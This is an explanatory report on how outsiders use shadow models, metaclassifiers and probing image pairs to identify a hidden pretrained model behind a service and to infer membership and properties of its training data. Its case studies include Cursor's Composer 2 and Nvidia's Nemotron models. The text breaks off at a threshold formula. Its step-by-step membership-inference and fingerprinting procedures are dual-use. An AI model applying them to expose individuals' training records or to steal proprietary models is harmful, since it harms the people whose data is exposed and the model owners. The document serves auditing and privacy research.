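# Identifying a hidden pretrained model and its training data with shadow models and probing inputs

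## A hidden pretrained model and the questions outsiders ask

A pretrained model is one that a group has trained on a large general dataset and that others reuse. Many companies that sell an AI service start from such a model instead of training their own. They add to it or train it further on their own data, and offer customers the result, called the downstream model. Customers can usually send it inputs and read its outputs, but they cannot see its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal values. Researchers call this black-box access. The company may never disclose which pretrained model it used or what data that model was trained on.

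Researchers in machine-learning security have found ways to recover some of this from outside. An investigator uses models they control to prepare inputs, sends those inputs to the service and compares the answers. Several research communities work on this and use different terms, so a paper may call the pretrained model the teacher, the encoder or the base model, and the downstream model the student.

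### The structure of a service

Write x for an input, say a photograph, and f for the pretrained model. f turns x into a list of numbers f(x), the features of the photograph. The operator adds new layers, h, and trains them on its own data to turn features into the answer it wants. The service computes

h(f(x))

and its interface returns that value or some part of it.

ResNet-50 is a public image model that turns a photograph into 2,048 features. An operator who wants to sort photographs into ten kinds of skin lesion can add a single layer with 2,048 × 10 weights and 10 offsets, or 20,490 new parameters. Nearly all of the service's parameters, roughly 23.5 million, belong to f, the pretrained model that the operator took from someone else.

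If f produces the same features for two different inputs, x and x′, then h(f(x)) and h(f(x′)) are also the same, whatever h is and whatever data the operator trained it on. An outsider can therefore learn something about f while knowing almost nothing about h.

That holds exactly only if the operator froze the pretrained layers, leaving the weights of f unchanged. The operator can also continue training f along with h, which is called fine-tuning. This changes f somewhat, so inputs that had identical features before may have only similar features afterwards. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains that both practices are common in transfer learning, which means reusing a trained model on a new task. The formula fits language models more loosely. Often there is no separate h, because the operator trains the existing weights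 further and wraps the model in instructions and filters. In that case, h stands for all of these changes together.

People can disagree about whether an operator froze the layers it borrowed. In January 2026 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT dropped Naver Cloud from a state programme for home-grown AI models. It objected that Naver had used outside weights "in a frozen state" for its encoders, the components that turn images or sound into features for a language model. The quotation comes from the translated briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). But Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), describes a vision encoder with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL that "remains unfrozen throughout training". The ministry may have meant a different Naver model. The dispute began with claims that the weights of Naver's vision encoder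 correlated highly with those of Qwen's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. Identical weights would have shown that the encoder was frozen, but a high correlation is also consistent with fine-tuning, which often changes weights only a little.

### What outsiders want to know, and why

An outsider may ask three things about a service of this kind:

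- Which pretrained model is inside it?
- What general facts hold of its training, such as the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) or the dataset?
- Was one particular record, say a patient's scan or a chapter of a novel, in the training data?

To identify the pretrained model, the investigator lists the known models that the service might use, called the candidate set, and looks for a fingerprint, which is a pattern of answers to chosen inputs that distinguishes one pretrained model and its derivatives from others. To learn general facts about training, the investigator usually trains a shadow model, which imitates the target but has known data and settings. Deciding whether a given record was in the training data is called membership inference. In a service of the form h(f(x)), membership is a separate question for the pretrained model f and the operator's new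 layers h, because they have separate training sets. For example, the operator may have trained h on a hospital's scans, while another company may have trained f years earlier on data that included a novelist's chapter.

Developers ask about a hidden pretrained model because they want to trace reuse of their own models. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2024 leak of the Miqu language model as an example. A developer who plans ahead can embed a secret mark in a model before release, which the survey calls watermarking. Everyone else has to rely on traits the model already has, so their conclusions are, in the survey's words, "probabilistic rather than cryptographically guaranteed". Auditors who want to check a licence or a claimed chain of custody are mostly in this second position. So are people who suspect that a company trained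 on their data, and they typically have access only to a public interface.

Attackers use the same techniques. Chen and colleagues show that identifying the pretrained model can help an attacker steal the downstream one. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups membership inference with attacks that reconstruct training data. The two are closely related because an attacker who can generate many plausible training texts needs a membership test to pick out the real ones.

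Buyers have become more interested in where a model came from, partly for political reasons. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The report is written to persuade, but its central technical complaint is fair. A company can adapt such a model, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin, and much of the resulting use is hard to track.

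### The case of Composer 2

One of the companies in that investigation was Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In March 2026 Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 and advertised it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local proxy server and reading the model's ID in an outgoing request.

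Cursor soon confirmed it. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in a blog post. Rush later named Kimi K2.5 in *A technical report on Composer 2* and described two phases of further training. The first was continued pretraining on data with an emphasis on code, and the second was large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

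Fynn identified Kimi K2.5 from a label that Cursor had neglected to hide, not by probing Composer 2. Had Cursor renamed the identifier, outsiders would have needed the methods described in this report, and Composer 2 would have been a hard target. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, put the base model's share of the total compute at only about a quarter. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model had, which is far more extensive than training 20,490 new parameters on top of a frozen ResNet. But compute is a poor measure of how far the weights moved, so the figure does not settle whether a fingerprint of Kimi K2.5 survived.

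*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's descent stays visible after heavy retraining, using Nvidia's Nemotron family. Nvidia documents that it started some Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen weights, some from Meta's Llama weights and some from its own. For each of 46 Nemotron models, the researchers computed a fingerprint from the model's output scores on fixed inputs, found its 100 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 1,159 models, and counted the Qwen models among them. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue, 28.1% of the neighbours of the Qwen-based Nemotrons and 3.9% of the neighbours of the Llama-based ones.

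So descent from Qwen does show on average, but the evidence is much weaker for a single model. The share of Qwen neighbours ran from 0% to 54% among the Qwen-based Nemotrons and from 1% to 38% among those with Nvidia's own weights, so a Nemotron with a share of 30% could belong to either group. The models with Nvidia's own weights also had more Qwen neighbours than chance would give, 20.4% on average. When the researchers compared weights instead of outputs, in a smaller catalogue, that excess disappeared (11.9%, against a base rate of 12.0%). One explanation is that Nvidia trained some of these models on text generated by Qwen models, which would make them behave like Qwen without descending from it. Chang and colleagues cannot rule out others, such as differences between the two catalogues.

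Whether anyone abroad can read a buyer's data depends on who hosts the model and who can update it. Fingerprinting the model to learn its lineage gives no evidence about either.

### What the methods assume

The most important assumption is that the candidate set contains the true model. A method that picks the best match will always return a candidate, even when the true model is missing. An investigator who compared Composer 2 with only American models would have picked an American one. Some services run on models that their makers never released, so no list an outsider can draw up will include them. A sound method must be able to return "none of these", and a surprising amount of the difficulty is in making it do so.

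Investigators also need data similar to the operator's, both to train shadow models and to learn how an unrelated model would respond to the same inputs. The second use matters because, as Liu and colleagues warn, training on a dataset very similar to the disputed one can produce the same signs as training on the disputed one itself. For example, a model trained on one newspaper's version of a news agency story can show signs of having been trained on another newspaper's version.

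The training recipe also matters. It includes which layers the operator froze, how long it trained, and which optimiser and settings it used. If the investigator's shadow models follow a different recipe, they may differ from the target for reasons unrelated to the question. Cursor published the recipe for Composer 2, but most operators don't publish theirs.

Finally, the service has to return something informative, and the model behind it has to stay the same between queries. Few methods need all of these conditions to hold fully. The method Chen and colleagues propose works without scores and without knowledge of the target's architecture or training dataset, but it still needs candidates to choose from.

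### What the service returns

Liu and colleagues distinguish white-box access, where the investigator has the weights, from grey-box access, where they have limited internal information, and black-box access, where they can only send queries. With black-box access, what the investigator can learn depends heavily on how much of h(f(x)) the interface returns.

| Output | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
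|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | The model file | Direct comparison with each candidate, as in the Naver dispute |
| Features | 2,048 numbers for a photograph | How f places inputs relative to each other, with no h in between |
| Scores for every answer | Beagle 0.71, basset 0.22, fox 0.07 | Confidence, near-ties, small shifts between similar inputs |
| Top label only | Beagle | Whether two inputs get the same answer |
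| Generated text | A paragraph | Wording, mistakes and refusals; confidence only if the service adds a score for each word or word-piece |

When an investigator sees only labels, the number of possible labels limits how much each query can reveal. With two possible labels, k queries can produce at most 2^k answer patterns, so separating 100 candidates takes at least seven queries (2^7 = 128). With ten labels, two queries could in principle be enough. Real investigations need more, because h is unknown and the same f can give different labels in different services. The fingerprints in the Nemotron study need output scores, so they would not work on a chat service that returns only text.

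### Transfer, and shadow models that need no training

An input transfers when an investigator prepares it on one model and it has the intended effect on another model that the investigator cannot inspect. For example, the investigator can download a candidate, f₁, and search for an altered photograph x′ that looks quite different from x but produces nearly the same features in f₁. The investigator then sends both photographs to the service. If the service contains f₁ with frozen layers, h receives nearly the same features for both and will almost always return the same label. If the service contains some other model, x′ was not designed to match x in that model, and the labels will often differ.

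The candidate serves here as a shadow model, a stand-in that the investigator can inspect and experiment on. Investigators ordinarily have to train a shadow model themselves, because the target's internals exist nowhere else. When the operator has reused a public model, however, most of those internals can be downloaded, and if the layers are frozen, the candidate is an exact copy of the reused component. Membership inference seldom allows this shortcut, because it compares models that trained on a record with models that did not, and public models rarely come in such pairs.

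Altered inputs can also transfer too broadly, fooling many unrelated models at once. Such inputs suit an attacker who only wants to cause errors, but they are useless for identification, which requires inputs that fool models descended from the candidate and no others.

### Measuring how well a test works

A test for a match or for membership usually produces a score. The investigator chooses a threshold above which the answer is yes, and describes the result with two rates.

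The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases that the test detects. If 200 records were in the training data and the test flags 60 of them, the TPR is 30%.

The false positive rate (FPR) of a test is the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. For example, if 1,000 records were not in the training data and the test flags 10 of them, the FPR is 1%.

Lowering the threshold raises both, so a TPR means little until one knows the FPR that goes with it. Careful papers fix the FPR at a low level, such as 1%, and report the TPR there. (Even a low FPR can yield mostly false accusations when true cases are rare.)

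The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two members score 0.9 and 0.6 and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.2, the member scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

AUC can hide a severe loss of privacy for a minority of members. A test that recognises one member in ten with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which looks barely better than guessing. Yet at an FPR of 1% its TPR is about 10.9%, and the members it recognises lose their privacy completely.

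Differential privacy is a guarantee that limits any such test in advance. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Informally, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. So no membership test for that record can have a TPR above e^ε × FPR + δ. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and an FPR of 1%, the TPR can be at most about 2.7%. With ε = 8 and the same δ and FPR, the formula gives a bound far above 100%, so it does not limit the TPR.

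## Building shadow models and reading attributes from them

When no public model can stand in for the target, the investigator has to train a substitute. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) developed a way to do this against commercial services that disclosed neither the type nor the structure of their models. Much later work keeps their procedure but changes what goes into it.

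Models often respond differently to records they trained on, usually with more confidence, and the procedure relies on this difference. An outsider doesn't know which records the target trained on, so they can't learn what the difference looks like from the target alone. They can learn it from shadow models, which they train themselves on known records.

### Shadow training step by step

1. Gather data that resembles the target's training data. For each shadow model, draw a training set and an equally large held-out set.
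2. Train each shadow model on its training set, imitating the target's recipe. If the target's owner used a commercial training platform, use the same platform, which will probably make the same hidden choices again.
3. Send each shadow model both of its sets and record the scores it returns. Label the scores "in" for training records and "out" for held-out ones.
4. Train a metaclassifier, a classifier that takes another model's outputs and predicts a fact about that model, to tell the "in" scores from the "out" scores. Shokri and colleagues trained a separate one for each class, because typical scores differ between classes.
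5. Send the disputed record to the target and give the resulting scores to the metaclassifier.

In one experiment, Shokri and colleagues trained a target model to sort customers into 100 shopping styles. They used Google's Prediction API, a training service since retired, and 10,000 shopping histories, each listing which of 600 products a customer had bought. They then trained 20 shadow models on the same service. Each shadow model supplied 10,000 "in" and 10,000 "out" records, so the metaclassifiers had 400,000 labelled examples, or about 4,000 per shopping style.

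The attack found 99.4% of the members, and its precision was 93.5%, meaning that 93.5% of the records it flagged were members. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would have had a precision of 50%. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 7%, which is high for evidence used to accuse someone. If one record in 100 had been a member, only about one flag in eight would have been correct.

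The target was also badly overfitted, classifying 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.9% of new ones. When the task had two shopping styles instead of 100, accuracy on new records rose to 98.4% and the attack's precision fell to 50.5%.

### How many shadow models

Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used one. It also replaced the separate metaclassifiers with a single one that takes only the three highest scores, in descending order. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this simpler design had a precision of 0.95 and found 95% of members. The original design, with ten shadow models and 100 metaclassifiers, had the same precision and found 94%.

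This was an easy target, since it classified only about 22% of new photographs correctly, 78 percentage points below its accuracy on its training set. But one shadow model can also be enough because a metaclassifier of this kind learns a single general rule, and one model supplies thousands of examples of it.

Other tests measure how models respond to a particular record when they have trained on it (IN models) and when they have not (OUT models). The best-known test of this kind, the likelihood-ratio attack, fits a bell curve to each group of responses, as *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes. Each shadow model gives only one response per record, so fitting the curves well takes many models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, trained 256 shadow models for this attack. With CIFAR-100, the training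 took about ten hours on eight A100 GPUs.

### A different architecture

Salem and colleagues also tried shadow models whose settings didn't match the target model's. On the shopping data, a matched shadow model gave a precision of 0.89 and found 86% of members. Halving the batch size, the number of hidden units and the regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting) lowered these figures to 0.86 and 83%. Doubling the settings instead lowered them to 0.82 and 80%.

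Using the wrong kind of shadow model hurt performance more. Salem and colleagues report that random forests, which combine many decision trees, made poor shadow models for a neural network. To address this, they trained one shadow model of each of three kinds and pooled the results. Pooling barely reduced performance when the target was a neural network or a logistic regression, but precision fell from 1.0 to 0.94 when the target was a random forest. This approach assumes that the pool includes the target's kind of model, much as identifying a pretrained model assumes that the candidate set contains it.

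Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, tested every pairing of four kinds of shadow model with four kinds of metaclassifier. The target was a decision tree that sorted shoppers into 20 styles. Random guesses about whether a shopper's record was in the training data would have been right half the time.

| Kind of shadow model | Accuracy with the worst metaclassifier | Accuracy with the best metaclassifier |
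|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (same as target) | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 72.6% | 88.1% |
| Logistic regression | 72.1% | 89.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 66.3% | 83.6% |

A mismatched shadow model could therefore do as well as a matched one, but only with the right metaclassifier, and an investigator cannot be sure which one that is. The choice of metaclassifier hardly mattered with matched shadow models. Logistic regression was the safest, scoring at least 83.6% with every kind of shadow model, though this result comes from one target on one dataset.

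Among modern image networks, Du and colleagues found that a mismatch between ResNet50 and VGG16, two common designs, had little effect on their attacks. Mismatches involving MobileNetV2, whose layers widen and then narrow again, weakened the attacks noticeably.

### Different data

Investigators seldom have a clean sample from the population that the target's training data came from. Shokri and colleagues tried three substitutes.

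For a target model trained on people's location check-ins, precision fell from 0.678 with clean shadow data to 0.666 with 10% of the features randomised and 0.613 with 20% randomised.

The second method used only summary statistics. It generated artificial shoppers by drawing each product independently, at the rate real customers bought it. This removes correlations between products, such as buyers of baby food being more likely to buy nappies, and precision fell from 0.935 to 0.795.

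For the third method, Shokri and colleagues needed no existing data because they generated records using the target model. They started with a random record, changed some of its features, and kept the change if the target became more confident that the record belonged to a chosen class. They repeated this until the target was confident enough. Precision was 0.896, but the attack now found only 53% of members, and in a few classes precision was below 0.1. Those classes were rare in the target's training data, so the search could not find good examples of them. The method also took 156 queries per record, or about 4.7 million for the 30,000 records they generated, which a service would probably notice.

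Truex and colleagues compared the effects of noise in the shadow data and in the disputed record. On a dataset of shoppers grouped into 50 styles, the heaviest noise in the shadow data lowered accuracy only from 88.5% to 87.7%, while the same noise in the disputed records lowered it to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, both kinds of noise lowered accuracy severely. A claimant checking whether a company trained on their record should at least make sure to test an exact copy.

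Salem and colleagues also trained the shadow model on a different kind of data from the target's. A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts gave a precision of 0.94 against a target trained on CIFAR-100 photographs. This was possible because their metaclassifier uses only the three highest scores, and members' scores looked much alike across the two datasets, as did non-members' scores. The method failed on pairs of datasets that lacked this similarity.

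They also tested an attack without a shadow model. They flagged a record as training data if the target's highest score for that record exceeded a threshold, which they set using the target's scores on random inputs. This attack had an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets but did poorly on others.

Shadow data may matter more than these experiments suggest, because they measured average performance, often against heavily overfitted targets, and with as many members as non-members. Du and colleagues used a stricter measure when they attacked a model trained on CIFAR-10 with shadow models trained on a different photograph collection, ImageNet. The attack's performance fell most at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is about the level an investigator needs before accusing anyone.

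### Training before or after the record is known

An investigator who already has the disputed record can train some shadow models with it and some without it. One who trains the shadow models first, and takes requests later, will almost always have only OUT models for any given record. Du and colleagues call the first setting adaptive and the second non-adaptive. (Other papers call them online and offline.)

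At a false positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-100, the likelihood-ratio attack found 37.6% of members in the adaptive setting and 8.6% in the non-adaptive one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 8.5% and 0.8%. Du and colleagues split the data differently in the two settings, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

They propose an improvement for each setting, which for the adaptive setting is a cascade. The investigator runs an ordinary attack, picks out the records whose membership status is nearly certain, and trains new shadow models that all include the near-certain members and leave out the near-certain non-members. The investigator then tests the remaining records again.

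This helps because the answers for different records are connected. Suppose the target is very confident about two nearly identical photographs. Training on either one could explain its confidence about both. Once the investigator is sure that the first was in the training set, the target's confidence about the second is weaker evidence that the second was there too.

On CIFAR-100, the cascade raised the share of members found from 37.6% to 45.4%, again at an FPR of 0.1%. It also raised the computing time from 10 hours to 71 hours. Most of the gain comes in the first few rounds, so an investigator can stop early.

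For the non-adaptive setting, Du and colleagues use proxies. The investigator searches their own data for records similar to the disputed one, such as the ten most similar photographs, and observes how shadow models trained on those records respond to them. These responses substitute for those of the missing IN models. This raised the share found from 8.6% to 11.5% with almost no extra computation, a useful gain but still far below 37.6%.

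### Reading other attributes from a model's answers

A metaclassifier can predict facts other than membership. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) describes one that predicts general facts about a model's training. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it contains an early example of optimising an input on many known models and then sending it to an unknown one. Several later fingerprinting methods depend on this idea.

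Oh and colleagues first trained 10,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The networks differed in 12 attributes, including the number of layers, the optimiser, the batch size and the training data. Each took about five minutes to train. The researchers discarded those with an accuracy below 98% and combined some of the rest into ensembles, which gave them 11,282 models. They used 5,000 to develop their methods and 1,000 as unknown targets.

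The first method sends the same 100 ordinary digit images to every known network. Each network returns ten scores per image, or 1,000 in all, and a metaclassifier learns to predict the 12 attributes from these scores.

Their second method optimises the query. Suppose that the investigator wants to know whether a network uses max-pooling, a step that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. They search for an image that networks with max-pooling classify as a "1" and networks without it classify as a "0". Write a(f) for the digit that stands for the attribute of network f, and L for the penalty for a wrong answer. The search is then to

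minimise over x: the average of L(f(x), a(f)) over the known networks f.

This method adjusts the image while keeping the networks' weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. The investigator needs full access to the known networks for this search, but only one label from the target. In 94.8% of cases, that label correctly indicated whether the target used max-pooling. The method needs a separate image for each attribute, and with digit classifiers it cannot handle an attribute with more than ten possible values.

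The third method combines the two, optimising 100 images and training a metaclassifier to read the scores.

| Method | Average accuracy over 12 attributes | Accuracy on which data the network trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 34.9% | 14.3% |
| 100 ordinary images, top label only | 39.5% | 30.7% |
| 100 ordinary images, all scores | 73.4% | 90.0% |
| One optimised image per attribute, top label only | 52.7% | 29.3% |
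| 100 optimised images, all scores | 80.1% | 95.6% |

The top labels for ordinary images were nearly useless for predicting a network's attributes, because all of these networks were accurate and nearly always agreed on the digit. Anyone identifying a model from labels alone faces the same problem. One optimised image per attribute did better on average than 100 ordinary ones, because the search selects images on which networks with different attributes disagree.

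However, optimising the image did not help to identify the training data from a label alone. The high figures in the last column require the full scores, and they measure how well the metaclassifier chose among seven known training sets: all of MNIST, either of two halves, or any of four quarters. The metaclassifier was trained on examples of all seven and could not have recognised any other dataset.

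Oh and colleagues also tested targets unlike the known networks. They measured how much of the method's advantage over chance survived:

(accuracy on unfamiliar targets − chance) ÷ (accuracy on familiar targets − chance).

When the known networks had two or three layers of each type and the targets had four, the combined method kept 80.7% of its advantage. When the targets used an unfamiliar optimiser and batch size, it kept 70.0%. The method with fixed queries kept 77.1% and 64.2% in the same two cases.

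A smaller experiment used 19 public models trained on ImageNet, from five architecture families. The fixed-query method correctly identified the family of a held-out model 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is closer to identifying a pretrained model, but these were complete public models that had not been adapted to a new task.

### Dropping the need for the target's training data

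In all the digit experiments, the known networks and the targets were trained on the same dataset or on parts of it. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the metaclassifier of Oh and colleagues on targets trained on different data. They trained it on models that classify cartoons, and it predicted the attributes of other cartoon models with about 80% accuracy. For models trained on photographs or sketches of the same kinds of object, accuracy fell to about 40%, close to the chance level of 39.8%.

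Changing the data hurt the metaclassifier's performance far more than changing the layers or optimiser had in the earlier experiments. A metaclassifier seems to learn how max-pooling affects a model's scores on cartoons, and that effect looks different on photographs.

DREAM requires less knowledge of the target: the investigator needs to know only which labels it can return. The revised version of *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that most services disclose these. The investigator collects data with those labels in several styles and trains thousands of models on each style. One network, the generator, then converts the models' scores into a shorter list of numbers. Other networks, the discriminators, learn to identify from that list which style a model was trained on, while the generator learns to make them fail. The resulting list should carry little information about style,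 and a metaclassifier predicts the attributes from it.

Li and colleagues tested DREAM on seven styles of image, three of objects and four of handwritten digits, always leaving the target's style out of training. Its average accuracy over nine attributes ranged from 48.0% to 56.9%, compared with 43.3% to 50.2% for a version of the older method also trained on several styles. DREAM was better in every case, by 3 to 8 percentage points.

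That is clearly better than guessing, but far below 80%. Some attributes are also much easier to infer than others. On one set of digits, DREAM detected batch normalisation (a step that rescales values inside the network) 91% of the time, but identified the batch size correctly only 41% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

Smaller mismatches lowered accuracy only slightly further. When the investigator's models were trained without two of the target's seven classes, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 50.0%. When the target's combination of attributes was absent from training, it fell from 52.4% to 51.5%.

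All of this work needs thousands of trained models. Oh and colleagues could train theirs in 40 days on a single GPU because digit classifiers are tiny, but no outsider could train thousands of large language models.

### Estimating the make-up of a dataset

An investigator may want to know a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have HIV. Researchers call this property inference. If P(x, y) is 1 for a record with the property and 0 for one without it, the investigator wants to estimate

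r = (1/n) · Σ P(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where n is the number of records.

Differential privacy is no answer to this, because the share of patients with HIV hardly depends on any one patient.

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) studied property inference in language models. They fine-tuned models on patient-doctor conversations and tried to estimate the share of female patients and the shares of conversations about mental disorders, digestive disorders and childbirth.

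The simpler attack counts how often a property appears in generated text. The investigator sends an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collects many continuations, and labels each one as having the property, lacking it or being unclear. The investigator then drops the unclear ones, computes the share with the property for each opening, and averages those shares. If 26 of the 40 remaining continuations of one opening describe a woman, and 30 of 50 do for another, the estimate is (0.65 + 0.60) / 2, or 62.5%.

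In the other attack, the investigator fine-tunes several shadow models for each of a range of known shares, records how often certain words occur in their output, and trains a metaclassifier to estimate the share from these frequencies. Huang and colleagues assume that the investigator already knows the pretrained model, the fine-tuning method, the instruction template and the size of the dataset, and has similar data that differs only in the share.

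Which attack works better depends on how the operator trained the model and where the property appears in the data. A model trained to produce only the doctor's answers gets little training in writing as a patient, so counting the patients it generates is unreliable. Huang and colleagues found the shadow-model attack particularly effective on such models when the property showed mainly in the patients' questions. They found simple counting highly effective when the model was trained on the whole conversation or the property showed in both questions and answers. Later work on defenses, such as *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), targets both attacks.

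### Noticing that the shadow models are unlike the target

The investigator usually can't inspect the target's training data, but can often find records that the target cannot have trained on, such as photographs taken after its release. These allow a direct check. Suppose that the investigator has set a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members on the shadow models. They send the target 1,000 new records and should see about ten flags, give or take three. If they see 40, the shadow models are a poor guide to the target. (The new records must resemble the old ones in other respects, or the check will measure that difference instead.)

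Such failures are common even under good conditions. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, gave the attacker 256 shadow models and data from the same population as the target's. Thresholds set on the shadow models still did not produce the intended false positive rate on the target. When at most 10% of the tested records were members, precision that had been nearly perfect often fell substantially.

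This check covers only non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the attack's success closely follows the ratio of a model's average error on new data to its error on training data. The owner can compute that ratio, but an outsider can measure only the error on new data. If the target is less overfitted than the shadow models, it can pass the check while the test misses most of the members, so a negative result is weak evidence that a record was absent.

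The investigator can also set one shadow model aside and treat it as the target, as Du and colleagues do when they choose thresholds for their cascade. If the method fails on a model made with the investigator's own recipe, it is unlikely to succeed on someone else's. Repeating this with several shadow models gives a normal range for accuracy and confidence on new data, and a target well outside that range was probably made with a different recipe.

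Metaclassifiers for attributes need a check of this kind even more, because they return a value for every attribute however much the target differs from the shadow models. Li and colleagues computed features from the scores of many models and plotted them in two dimensions. At the start of DREAM's training, before the generator had learned to remove the differences, models trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches formed three separate clusters. An investigator can plot the target among their own shadow models in the same way. If the target lies far from all of them, accuracy will probably be closer to the 40% that Li and colleagues measured across styles than to the 80% they measured within one style.

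## Identifying the pretrained layers of an image classifier from its labels

If an operator probably built an image service on one of a few public models, an investigator can download those models and use each one to design images that reveal whether the service contains it. This doesn't require training thousands of shadow models.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, did this for services that return scores. They assumed that the operator had frozen the whole pretrained model f and added a single layer, so that the service computes

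S(x) = W · f(x) + b,

where W holds the new layer's weights and b its offsets. For each candidate, they searched for an image that makes every feature zero. If the service contains that candidate, W · f(x) vanishes and only the offsets remain. These are usually small and similar, so the scores come out almost equal. An ordinary photograph, or an image made for the wrong candidate, usually produces very unequal scores.

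Wang and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality. It is 0 when all scores are equal and, with 17 classes, 16/17 (about 0.94) when one class has the entire score. They built seven services from seven pretrained models and averaged the coefficient over ten images per candidate. The average was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for every wrong one, so they suggest a cut-off of 0.1. The method could even distinguish two releases of Google's InceptionV3 that have the same architecture but different weights.

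This method fails when the operator retrains more than the last layer. On two such services, the coefficient was always above 0.839. The method also needs the scores, because the top label alone doesn't show how narrowly the service chose it. Chen and colleagues developed another method for an investigator who has the candidates' weights but sees only the service's top label.

### Making a pair of images

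The investigator starts with an ordinary photograph x, the probing image, and searches for a second image x′ with nearly the same features in the candidate f:

minimise over x′: ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖, with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 255.

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. As in the search Oh and colleagues used, the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

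The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each pixel in the direction that reduces the distance. Left alone, it could push a pixel to 270 or −12, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Chen and colleagues avoid this with a change of variable. They give each pixel a free number u and set

pixel = (255 / 2) · (tanh(u) + 1).

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of u gives a valid pixel. For example, u = 0 gives 127.5, u = 1 gives about 225 and u = −3 gives about 0.6. The search adjusts u instead of the pixel, starting from u = 0 everywhere, which is a uniform grey image, and takes 30,000 steps. The finished image looks like abstract noise.

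The search never reaches a perfect match, and rounding the pixels to whole numbers also shifts the features slightly. Chen and colleagues therefore check that the complete candidate, with its original output layer, gives x and x′ the same label. If it doesn't, they discard x′ and make another.

If the service contains f with frozen layers, a small difference in features usually leaves the label unchanged. Suppose that the operator added one layer and that, on x, the score for label i exceeds the score for label j by a margin m. Replacing x with x′ can reduce that margin by at most

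‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the new layer's weights for the two labels. If m is 2.0, the weights are 1.5 apart and the features are 0.4 apart, the margin shrinks by at most 0.6, and label i still wins. If the service contains a different model, the search puts no such limit on the change, but the two labels can still agree by coincidence. That is why the investigator needs many pairs.

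The layer the features come from matters. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so an image x′ that matches a photograph x there has to reproduce much of its detail. In the extreme case, x′ is a copy of x, and every model gives it the same label as x. Deep layers respond to more abstract patterns, so x′ can match x there while looking nothing like it. Chen and colleagues use the candidate's entire convolutional part, the layers that scan an image for patterns. For the VGG16 and VGG19 models, they also include all the later layers except the last.

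The investigator can make the pairs offline and reuse them on any number of services. But the search requires the candidate's weights, so it doesn't work for a candidate available only as a service. The investigator also has to know how the service resizes and prepares images.

### From matches to an answer

For each candidate, the investigator sends N pairs and computes the matching proportion, the share of pairs whose two images received the same label. The candidate with the highest proportion wins if that proportion reaches a threshold. Otherwise the method returns "no answer". For a service with c classes, the threshold is

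τ = max(1.5/c, 0.3).

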